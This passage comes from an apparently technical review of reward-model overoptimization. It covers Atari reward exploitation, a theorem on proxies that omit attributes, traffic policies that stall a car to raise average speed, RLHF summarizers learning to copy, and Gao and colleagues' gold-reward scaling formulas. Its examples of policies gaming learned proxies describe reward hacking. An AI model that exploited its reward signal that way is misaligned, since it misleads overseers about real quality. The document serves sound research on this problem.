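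When the labels came from the oracle, the reward models' rewards generally tracked the game score well when summed over 1,000 steps. The match was looser over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploitation partly to badly timed rewards. For example, if a reward model gives a reward just before the player picks up an object, a policy can collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the object and backing away. Rare rewards were a further problem in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because most pairs of clips contained no reward and their labels carried little information.

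Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. With continuing feedback, exploitative behavior soon shows up in the clips, the judge marks it down, and the next update to the reward model removes the incentive. They still saw temporary drops in the game score while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that reprinted one of the plots, also recommended continuing feedback, but described exploitation of reward models as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

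This test shares most features of the 2022 experiment: a fixed learned proxy, a readily available true score, and plots of both as optimization proceeds. It also used the best reward model in each game, which made success more likely and so makes the failures stronger evidence. But the plots show only one training run per game, and this kind of failure did not appear in six of the nine games. The results establish that the effect exists, but they are too few to estimate where the true score peaks or how fast it falls afterward.

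The test also mixes overoptimization with poor guidance early in training. A policy trained from scratch plays clumsily at first, and clumsy play may be rare in the labeled clips of a system that has already learned to play. The policy can therefore fail because the reward model guides it poorly at the start.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested learned reward models in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, by training new policies on them. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained while the labels were being collected, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each, for 50 runs. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. The researchers suspect that the longer runs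 filled the dataset with good behavior and left few examples of the transition from bad to good. They did not see the same effect in small grid worlds, so it may not be general.

In one grid world, McKinney and colleagues also found that averaging five reward models removed the failures. With a single model, some new policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse. Individual networks sometimes gave very high rewards to places that the labeled data did not cover, and averaging lowered these mistaken rewards. The original policy performed about the same with or without averaging, so a developer who checked only that policy would have missed the difference between the reward models.

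### When a proxy leaves something out

Learned reward models fail in ways that are hard to predict from first principles. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a simpler case, in which the proxy is accurate about everything it measures but leaves some things out.

In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 holds, where C also rises with each attribute. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The machine then changes the state step by step to raise the proxy as much as possible.

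The example is a system that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four values, and the resource limit is that their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement, so the proxy is the sum of those two. The values below illustrate one path along the resource limit.

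| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The decline is steepest at the end, where the last 0.14 points of proxy cost almost 2 points of true utility. This is the trade-off from the circle example, with four attributes instead of two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute:

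sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the example, this equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so moving resources towards them raises utility. The sensitivities are equal at 5 and 5, and any further transfer lowers utility.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for any utility level u, however low, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. The proxy then has a highest value within that set. In the state where the proxy reaches that value, the machine can lower an omitted attribute a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This raises the proxy above its highest value within the set, so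 the new state must lie outside the set and be worse than u. A machine that keeps raising the proxy therefore ends up below u, whatever algorithm it uses.

The argument requires that the omitted attributes can fall far enough and that lowering them always frees resources. In the recommendation example, lowering an attribute below zero no longer frees resources, because negative values add to the sum of squares just as positive ones do, so utility stops falling at 14.14.

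The theorem also doesn't guarantee an initial improvement. To guarantee one, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy is built from the attributes that are most sensitive at the start and that the machine does not waste resources. If the machine may destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. They prove that it can help to hold the omitted attributes constant or to let the person revise the proxy at short intervals. Revising the proxy amounts to the continuing feedback that prevented lasting exploitation in Atari. Holding the omitted attributes constant is harder, since a designer who could list them all might have put them in the proxy.

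Gao and colleagues later described the curves from this model as very similar to their own. The resemblance is suggestive, but the theoretical curve's shape follows from the chosen utility and constraint, and its horizontal axis counts iterations of an unspecified optimizer. The curve doesn't provide an estimate of where a real reward model's peak should fall.

Later theory has extended the argument to other settings. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Karwowski and colleagues described policies that make a sequence of decisions geometrically. In their account, the possible behaviors form a many-sided solid, and the best policies for the proxy and the true reward separate once optimization reaches a face where the two rewards disagree. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell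 among proposals to limit optimization power.

### Stronger policies under hand-written rewards

If optimizing a flawed proxy eventually does harm, a more capable policy might reach that point sooner. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Each had a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, for a total of nine proxies. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and some covered only part of the environment.

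The researchers mainly varied the size of the policy network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the environment.

| Environment | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the policy controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true objective includes short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the others slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway drove faster, so average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never arrived.

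Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition, meaning a threshold of capability at which behavior changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. However, the evidence that the drop is sudden is limited. For traffic and COVID-19, Pan and colleagues released only 10 to 23 policies per task, after leaving out ambiguous cases. With so few points across a large range of network sizes, a steep but gradual decline could look like a jump.

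They also varied other forms of capability. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Later work on language models found the same rise and fall. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward.

Across 30 simulated runs of each policy, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even for policies that exploited the proxy, so the failures did not depend on a plainly wrong proxy. The correlation was usually weaker after training than early in training. This fits the extremal account of proxy failure.

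A program can compute the true reward exactly, but researchers still have to choose it. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk, which was the proxy, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was cost, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Many patients would prefer this result. The traffic case is more convincing because few people would defend leaving a car on the ramp.

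These environments have since become a benchmark. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons between the policy that reward produces and a reference policy. This took substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. As in the Atari work, a program supplied the labels.

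### No common distance and no fitted curve

None of these studies plotted the true score against distance from a starting policy. Their horizontal axes were training steps, iterations or network size, and a step in Hero has no clear equivalent in a traffic simulation. Pan and colleagues did measure distances between policies, using quantities related to the KL divergence, but only to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one. Each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, on an accuracy measure where chance gives 50%, so distance from the trusted policy was an unreliable sign of harm.

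KL divergence would also have been awkward to use in Atari. By the end of training, the policies of Ibarz and colleagues chose their favorite of 18 actions about 99% of the time and each of the others about 0.06% of the time. If two such policies prefer different actions at a given moment, that moment adds about 7.4 nats, and a game has thousands of moments. OpenAI's summarization policies typically peaked at around 10 nats in total. Most of the divergence of a policy trained from scratch would also come from learning to play. A language model can already write acceptable answers before optimization begins, so its starting point is a more useful baseline.

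None of these experiments tested the effect of the reward model's size either. Ibarz and colleagues reused the Atari network of Christiano and colleagues with minor changes, and Pan and colleagues varied the policy while keeping the hand-written rewards fixed. Gao and colleagues later compared reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, the smallest more than ten times the size of the Atari network. Ibarz and colleagues varied the number of labels sixfold, but their reward models kept learning during training, so the results do not show how extra data changes the decline in true reward when the reward model is frozen. The oracle's labels were free, so labeling costs cannot explain why nobody ran these comparisons in Atari.

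No one fitted a curve to part of the data from these experiments and used it to predict the rest. Pan and colleagues doubted that such extrapolation would be enough for safety, because the trend among small networks did not predict the abrupt change in larger ones. If learned reward models failed as abruptly, measurements taken before the peak would be of little use in predicting what happened after it.

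## Overoptimization seen through human labels, 2019 to 2022

No program can compute how good a summary or an answer is, so researchers who optimize language models have to get the true score from people. Four projects did this on a large scale before the 2022 measurement. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize text (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries in 2020, and *WebGPT* covered long answers in 2021. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained a general assistant (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

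| Project | Largest policy (parameters) | Human comparisons | Labelers' agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million | 60,000 per main summarization model | 38% (chance 25%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion | 64,832 | 77% (chance 50%) |
| *WebGPT* | 175 billion | 21,548 | 74% (chance 50%) |
| Bai and colleagues | 52 billion | about 162,000 | about 63% (chance 50%) |

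The agreement rates are only roughly comparable. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers chose among four outputs instead of two. Their main text gives 46% for summaries, but an appendix lists that as the rate between labelers and gives 38% for agreement between labelers and researchers. Agreement also varied within the 2020 project, from about 65% for the hardest pairs and weakest labelers to about 85% for the easiest pairs and best labelers.

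### When labelers reward the wrong thing

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. For the style tasks, 5,000 human comparisons were enough. Labelers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description. The researchers adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the KL divergence from the original model at about 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for vivid description.

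For summaries, which were harder, the researchers kept collecting labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during training, much as the Atari experiments had done. Comparing two finished models took more than 3,000 judgments, with three labelers judging each of 1,024 posts or articles. Labelers preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles.

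The researchers found this worrying because the policy had learned to copy. 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries came straight from the source. Labelers also liked a cruder form of copying, preferring the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% of the time for news.

Copying helps keep summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each of the two datasets, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But they didn't think accuracy explained why labelers preferred copied text to human-written summaries. Labelers could work faster by checking for copying. The researchers concluded that the labelers were judging something different from the quality the model was meant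 to learn, and that collecting labels continuously had made this hard to notice in time.

The labelers' judgments were therefore a flawed proxy too. New labels can correct a reward model that no longer matches those judgments, but they can't correct mistakes in the judgments themselves. In this case, the new labels probably reinforced the copying.

Later evidence partly justifies the labelers' preference for copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 news comparisons and found 20 in which labelers strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. The reference omitted a key point in 13 of those cases and contained information that was not in the article in 10. On Reddit posts, however, copied sentences did poorly with the 2020 project's labelers, who had more training. This suggests the 2019 preference did come from a shortcut, although the 2020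 project had also removed many weak reference summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues also ran one experiment in which a small classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labelers and always chose the continuation it rated most positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these synthetic labels, a 124-million-parameter policy scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's ratings. The experiment used a fixed model to judge a language model three years before the gold reward model was introduced. The researchers ran it to check that their method worked, holding the policy to about 8 nats, and did not look for the point where a learned proxy fails. The classifier was also a poor substitute for people on the actual task, since labelers preferred the policy trained on human labels to the one trained on the classifier in 77% of cases.

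### A rise and fall judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues worked hard to improve label quality. They collected comparisons in large batches, put labelers through paid training, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. The training set took thousands of labeler hours, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days. They usually collected only one label per comparison, even though using the majority of three labels would have raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

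Tuning improved the policies. Labelers preferred summaries from a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

To find out how far they could optimize against a reward model, the researchers kept one with 1.3 billion parameters fixed and used PPO to train a series of policies on its scores, each with a different KL penalty. A weaker penalty lets the policy move farther from its starting point. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers plotted the share of wins alongside the share the reward model predicted.

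The win rate rose under light optimization, then fell with further optimization. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preference, so people tended to prefer policies with lower predicted scores.

The figure is less precise about where the decline begins. An appendix lists three policies trained against this reward model with penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, which ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the starting policy. Halving the penalty from 0.10 to 0.05 thus multiplied the distance by five. Another policy, whose outputs the paper prints, reached 250 nats. The error bars show one standard error, but the paper does not give the number of policies or labels behind each point.

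The training data for the next reward model includes 981, 215 and 208 comparisons between those three policies and the references. If the points in the figure are based on similar numbers of comparisons, their standard errors are between about 1.6 and 3.5 percentage points. That would be precise enough to establish a collapse, but not to locate the top of a nearly flat peak.

The outputs at 250 nats are obviously bad. One begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Summaries of unrelated posts reuse the same misspellings and stock phrases, and most end with a plea for help. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

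The pleas for help may have arisen because about two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and people who write such posts often want advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered version about 66% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the original about 75% of the time. The policy at 250 nats had trained against an earlier version of the smaller model, so the connection is only suggestive. It fits the causal kind of failure, because good summaries of these posts often contain a request for advice, but adding one doesn't make a summary good.

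### Comparing two proxies

The same project compared its reward models with ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. The researchers selected summaries by ROUGE or by a reward model, using best-of-n with n as high as 2,048, or about 6.6 nats, and people then judged the selected summaries. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

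ROUGE predicted labelers' preferences poorly even before optimization. It matched the labeler's choice for 58% of summary pairs from a model trained only by imitation. For pairs from the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the rate was 50%, no better than chance. The larger reward model's rate also fell, from 71% to 62%. But agreement between labelers dropped from 69% to 60% on the same sets, so part of the decline occurred because the better policy's summaries were harder to tell apart.

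The two later OpenAI projects also measured how a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs depends on its size and data. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.8 percentage points from doubling the model and 1.1 from doubling the number of comparisons. *WebGPT* gained 0.4 points from doubling the model and 1.8 from doubling the comparisons. These figures can help a developer decide whether to pay for a larger model or more comparisons, but they don't measure how much optimization each reward model can withstand. Measuring that with human judges would require a new series of policies and a new round of labels for every reward model.

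### Best-of-n as a measuring instrument

Labeling took especially long for *WebGPT*, because labelers checked each claim in an answer against the passages the model had quoted. Each comparison took about 10 minutes, so the full set took roughly 3,600 hours. The researchers reserved about 5,500 comparisons for evaluation.

In WebGPT's main results, human labelers preferred best-of-64 answers to those of the unoptimized 175-billion-parameter model 68% of the time, and preferred reinforcement-learning answers 58% of the time. One possible reason for the gap is that the reward model was trained mainly on imitation and best-of-n outputs, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit. Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement-learning policy helped little further.

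The researchers vouched for their second reward model, which replaced human judges in the scaling experiments, only for policies trained without reinforcement learning. This restriction is serious because best-of-64 covers only the first 3.2 nats of KL divergence, and no decline appeared in that range. To decide when to stop reinforcement learning, they asked people to compare a couple of KL budgets, but only for the largest model, and settled on about 12 nats. That result then guided their choice of 10.5 and 6.8 nats for the two smaller models.

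In an April 2022 post, OpenAI recommended best-of-n for studying Goodhart's law because it is reliable and easy to analyze. The post's figure of about 10 nats before summaries get worse is best read as a rule of thumb. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies had moved 14 and 18 nats, and labelers still preferred their summaries to the reference summaries. Those policies may have been slightly past their peak but still good, or the newer reward models may have let them move further before quality peaked. OpenAI hoped that better reward models would let policies move much further.

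### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues used a KL penalty so weak that a divergence of 100 nats would lower the reward by only 0.1 points. The reward model's score was nearly linear in the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. Policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model gave roughly parallel lines.

Their explanation starts with a small change to the policy. Write the new policy as π₀ + εv, where v gives the direction of the change and ε its size. Probabilities must still add up to 1, so the entries of v add up to zero. Expanding the logarithm in the KL divergence then gives

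KL ≈ (ε²/2) · Σ v(y)² / π₀(y)

change in average reward = ε · Σ v(y) r(y)

The KL divergence grows with ε² because the terms in ε cancel. The reward grows with ε, provided the direction v raises reward at all. Small changes to the initial policy are likely to affect the reward, since nobody has optimized the policy for it. The reward gained is therefore proportional to √KL.

A policy with two equally likely outputs, worth 1 and 0, shows how far the approximation holds.

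| Probability of the better output | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | Gain ÷ √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.60 |

Doubling the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 takes about four times the KL divergence. The ratio in the last column declines slowly as the change becomes large.

Bai and colleagues inferred that most of training stays in the small-change region. That is hard to accept for a whole response, because at 10 nats a typical output of the new policy is about 22,000 times more likely than under the old one. The argument is more plausible for single tokens, the word fragments a model produces one at a time. Ten nats spread over 100 tokens is only 0.1 nats per token, and the square-root relation still holds if the small gains in reward add up.

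The relation can also hold without small changes. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy for a KL penalty of strength λ:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ)

If the initial policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, this policy raises the average score by exactly s·√(2·KL). With s = 1, it gains 4 points at a KL of 8 nats and 8 points at 32 nats. No other policy at the same KL can gain more, so the straight line in √KL is an upper limit on reward in this special case. Bai and colleagues guessed that it might be an upper limit in general.

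All of this concerns the proxy score. A straight line that keeps rising gives no warning of a peak in the true score.

### Scoring with the other half of the data

Bai and colleagues also had people judge their assistant at several stages of training. Its ratings rose substantially, but by less than the reward model had predicted. Much of this large shortfall arose because the predictions used single replies in dialogues that other models had helped write, whereas the raters had talked with the assistant being tested from the first message.

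Early versions of the assistant failed in an obvious way, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the training data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the range the data covered well. The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

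A more general problem was that the reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little data. To address this, the team collected new helpfulness comparisons from its latest policies and retrained roughly every week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, people preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on a mixture that included these newer comparisons. Continuing feedback had also helped in Atari.

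New human ratings were slow and expensive, so the team split about 140,000 existing comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against the first model and scored it with the second as a check. The study used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher score. Bai and colleagues described the policy as over-optimized, but the gap shows only that the other score was lower, not that it fell as training continued.

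They also concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Part of their evidence is that larger models separated the policies more sharply when used as judges, which doesn't test whether they resist exploitation. In a better comparison, they trained small policies against either a 52-billion-parameter reward model or one the same size as the policy. The policies trained against small reward models eventually did poorly. However, the judge was another 52-billion-parameter model, which may have given higher scores to policies trained against a model like itself. The responses in these tests were also short, at no more than 32 tokens.

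The main weakness of the split is that both halves came from the same labelers, who mostly compared outputs from the same few models. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the two reward models could therefore share errors. For example, labelers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Both reward models could learn that preference, and a policy that invented web addresses would then score well on both.

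## The 2022 experiment with a gold reward model

WebGPT and the Anthropic project had already used one reward model to judge policies optimized against another, but the researchers still treated the judge's scores as estimates of human opinion. In October 2022, Gao and colleagues instead defined the score of one large reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. Because scoring an output took one pass through a model instead of a person's time, they could track the true score from the first small changes in the policy to well past the peak.

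### The gold model and its labels

The experiment uses components from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that follows written instructions. The prompts are instructions for many kinds of tasks. The gold model is InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The main policy has 1.2 billion parameters and was first trained on human-written answers for two passes.

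The proxies have between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and share GPT-3's design, with an added layer that outputs a score. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because their accuracy was near chance and their results did not follow the trend. Low accuracy is a fair reason to exclude a proxy, but excluding these two means that the trends apply only to reward models with accuracy clearly above chance.

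For each comparison, the policy wrote two outputs for the same prompt, and the gold model scored both and labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way, trained the proxies on up to 90,000 of them, and held out the other 10,000 to measure how well each proxy predicted new labels.

The higher-scoring output wins every comparison, however small the gap. A more realistic method would draw each label at random using the Bradley-Terry probability, so an output with a 0.2-point lead would win only 55% of the time. The researchers tried this and got noisier results. When Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a bigger gold model, random drawing reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The 90,000 comparisons in the 2022 experiment are therefore much less noisy than 90,000 human judgments would be, and probably more useful.

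This design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. In a forum post, Gao and colleagues said this second gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. The 2023 version of the paper adds that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. A 3-billion-parameter proxy can probably reproduce much of what a 6-billion-parameter model of the same family computes, including its mistakes.

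The claim of a lower bound is plausible but not guaranteed. A heavily optimized policy produces text unlike anything in the gold model's training data, and the gold score could fall on that text even if a person saw no decline in quality.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, Gao and colleagues recentered each model by subtracting the initial policy's average score. Every curve therefore starts at zero and shows the gain over the initial policy. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold gain of 1 equals one standard deviation. They later decided this scaling was unnecessary but kept it.

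The proxies also need recalibration, because a narrow win and a clear win get the same label in training. A proxy that ranked every pair correctly could keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores. A real proxy's errors limit this, since a confident wrong prediction raises the loss sharply. The size of a proxy's scores therefore depends partly on its accuracy, and a one-point increase means something different for each proxy.

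To correct this, the researchers converted the gap between the gold model's scores on each held-out pair into a probability, called a soft label. They then multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that made its predicted probabilities best fit the soft labels. Suppose that whenever two outputs' gold scores differ by 1 point, implying a 73% chance that the better one wins, a proxy's scores differ by 4 points, implying 98%. Multiplying the proxy's scores by 0.25 makes the two agree. A proxy whose scores were unrelated to the gold scores would get a multiplier of about zero.

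The researchers made these adjustments after running the experiments. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the outputs, so it still selects the same ones. Reinforcement learning could in principle respond to the size of the reward, but the training algorithm, Adam, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels a constant factor. The researchers therefore expected little or no effect on the policies.

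### Optimizing against a fixed proxy

Each proxy stays fixed after training, like the frozen reward models in the Atari test. For best-of-n, the policy generates a large pool of outputs for each prompt, and the proxy and the gold model both score them. *WebGPT*'s estimator then gives the average proxy and gold scores of the output with the highest proxy score among n samples, for every n up to the size of the pool.

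The experiment calculates the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. This value can be far too high for instructions with short answers, because the policy will write the same answer many times in a large pool. Beirami and colleagues have since proposed an estimator that corrects for this using the winning answer's probability under the initial policy. Anyone repeating the experiment with many short-answer prompts should use it, because otherwise the points for large n will appear too far to the right.

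For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO and set the KL penalty to zero in the main runs. The KL divergence from the initial policy then rose almost steadily during training, so they could cover a range of divergences in one run by scoring the policy's outputs at intervals. They mostly kept PPO's default settings and warned that other settings might produce different trends.

The appendix follows one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", through best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

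| n | Subject of the winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n grows, while the gold score jumps up and down. The smooth curves in the paper appear only after averaging over many prompts. The usual answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the pothole counts as the better answer in the experiment because it has a higher gold score, which the experiment defines as the truth.

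### The two formulas and their peaks

With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β controls how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers fit these coefficients separately for each optimizer, and the values also depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on.

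The formulas differ in how R/d, the average gain per unit of distance, declines. It falls by β each time d increases by 1 for best-of-n, and each time d is multiplied by e (about 2.72) for reinforcement learning, where the decline therefore slows as d grows. If the formulas hold, plotting R/d against d for best-of-n, or against log d for reinforcement learning, should give a straight line, although dividing by d magnifies noise when d is small.

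The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1) and R = βd

The second R follows because α − β log d equals β at the peak. The paper's caption for the plot of predicted best-of-n peak scores gives the formula as α/(2β), but that is the distance at the peak. The score there is α²/(4β).

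The coefficients in the next table are invented. Best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.2, so its gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. Reinforcement learning has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

| KL (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | d | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 3.2 | 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| 5.9 | 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
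| 6.25 | about 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10.0 | 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 54.6 | out of reach | 7.39 | – | 1.48 (peak) |

The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so a developer does not need to locate its peak exactly. Stopping 20% short of the peak distance or 20% beyond it loses 4% of the maximum gain, and stopping at half the distance loses 25%.

Both formulas eventually give gains below zero, meaning the policy is worse than before optimization. For best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. In the example that is 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per answer. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. A training run can reach such distances much more easily than best-of-n.

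### Choosing and testing the formulas

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different ones on their curves for many proxy sizes and amounts of data. They suspected a deeper theoretical reason for the shapes but did not derive the formulas from theory. A formula picked for its fit will match the data used to pick it, so data the researchers had not yet seen provide better evidence.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" settled on its formula for best-of-n using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The paper reports that the formula then accurately predicted the scores in a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. It shows the match in plots but doesn't give the size of the error.

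The test increases n sixtyfold, from 1,000 to 60,000, but increases the distance d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. It can still separate formulas that look alike on the earlier data. Suppose the invented best-of-n curve is the true one, and an experimenter fits the logarithmic formula to it by matching the values at d = 1 and at n = 1,000. The two curves never differ by more than 0.06 between n = 4 and n = 1,000. At n = 60,000, the true gain has fallen to 1.16, while the logarithmic formula gives 1.36 and is still rising.

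The test for reinforcement learning was weaker because the researchers had already seen whole curves when they chose the formula. They fitted α and β to the early part of each curve and compared the fitted formula with the rest. This tests whether early data can determine the coefficients, but it is less informative about whether the formula is right.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests two other formulas for reinforcement learning. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gave much worse extrapolation. A power law, R = d(α − βd^γ), needed a third coefficient, and its best fits had a small γ. When γ is small, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the power law turns into the logarithmic formula with different coefficients. With γ = 1, the power law is the best-of-n formula. The reinforcement learning and best-of-n formulas thus belong to one family, and the difference between the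 two optimizers is how quickly the losses build up with distance.

The researchers tried these alternatives because the slope of the logarithmic formula, α − β − β log d, grows without limit as d approaches zero. This would mean that the first tiny change to the policy brings an infinite gain per unit of distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the formula probably fails at the origin.

Aouad and colleagues apply the upper limit on reward for normally distributed scores to the gold score. If the initial policy's gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, no policy can gain more than 1.41 per unit of d. The invented reinforcement-learning curve exceeds this limit only when d is below about 0.017, which is a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The flaw therefore matters for theory but has almost no effect on the part of the curve a developer would use.

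In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the gold score levels off as optimization continues if the policy makes the best use of its preference data. The score falls only if the proxy uses the data less well, so the limit doesn't explain the decline.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to explain the single peak in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. According to their theorem for best-of-n, if the true reward is bounded and never negative, the expected true score either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once.

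As written, the theorem is too general. Let u be an output's rank on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and suppose its true reward is 1 + u − 2u¹⁰ + 3u¹⁰⁰. The average of uᵏ among best-of-n winners is n/(n + k), so the expected true score is

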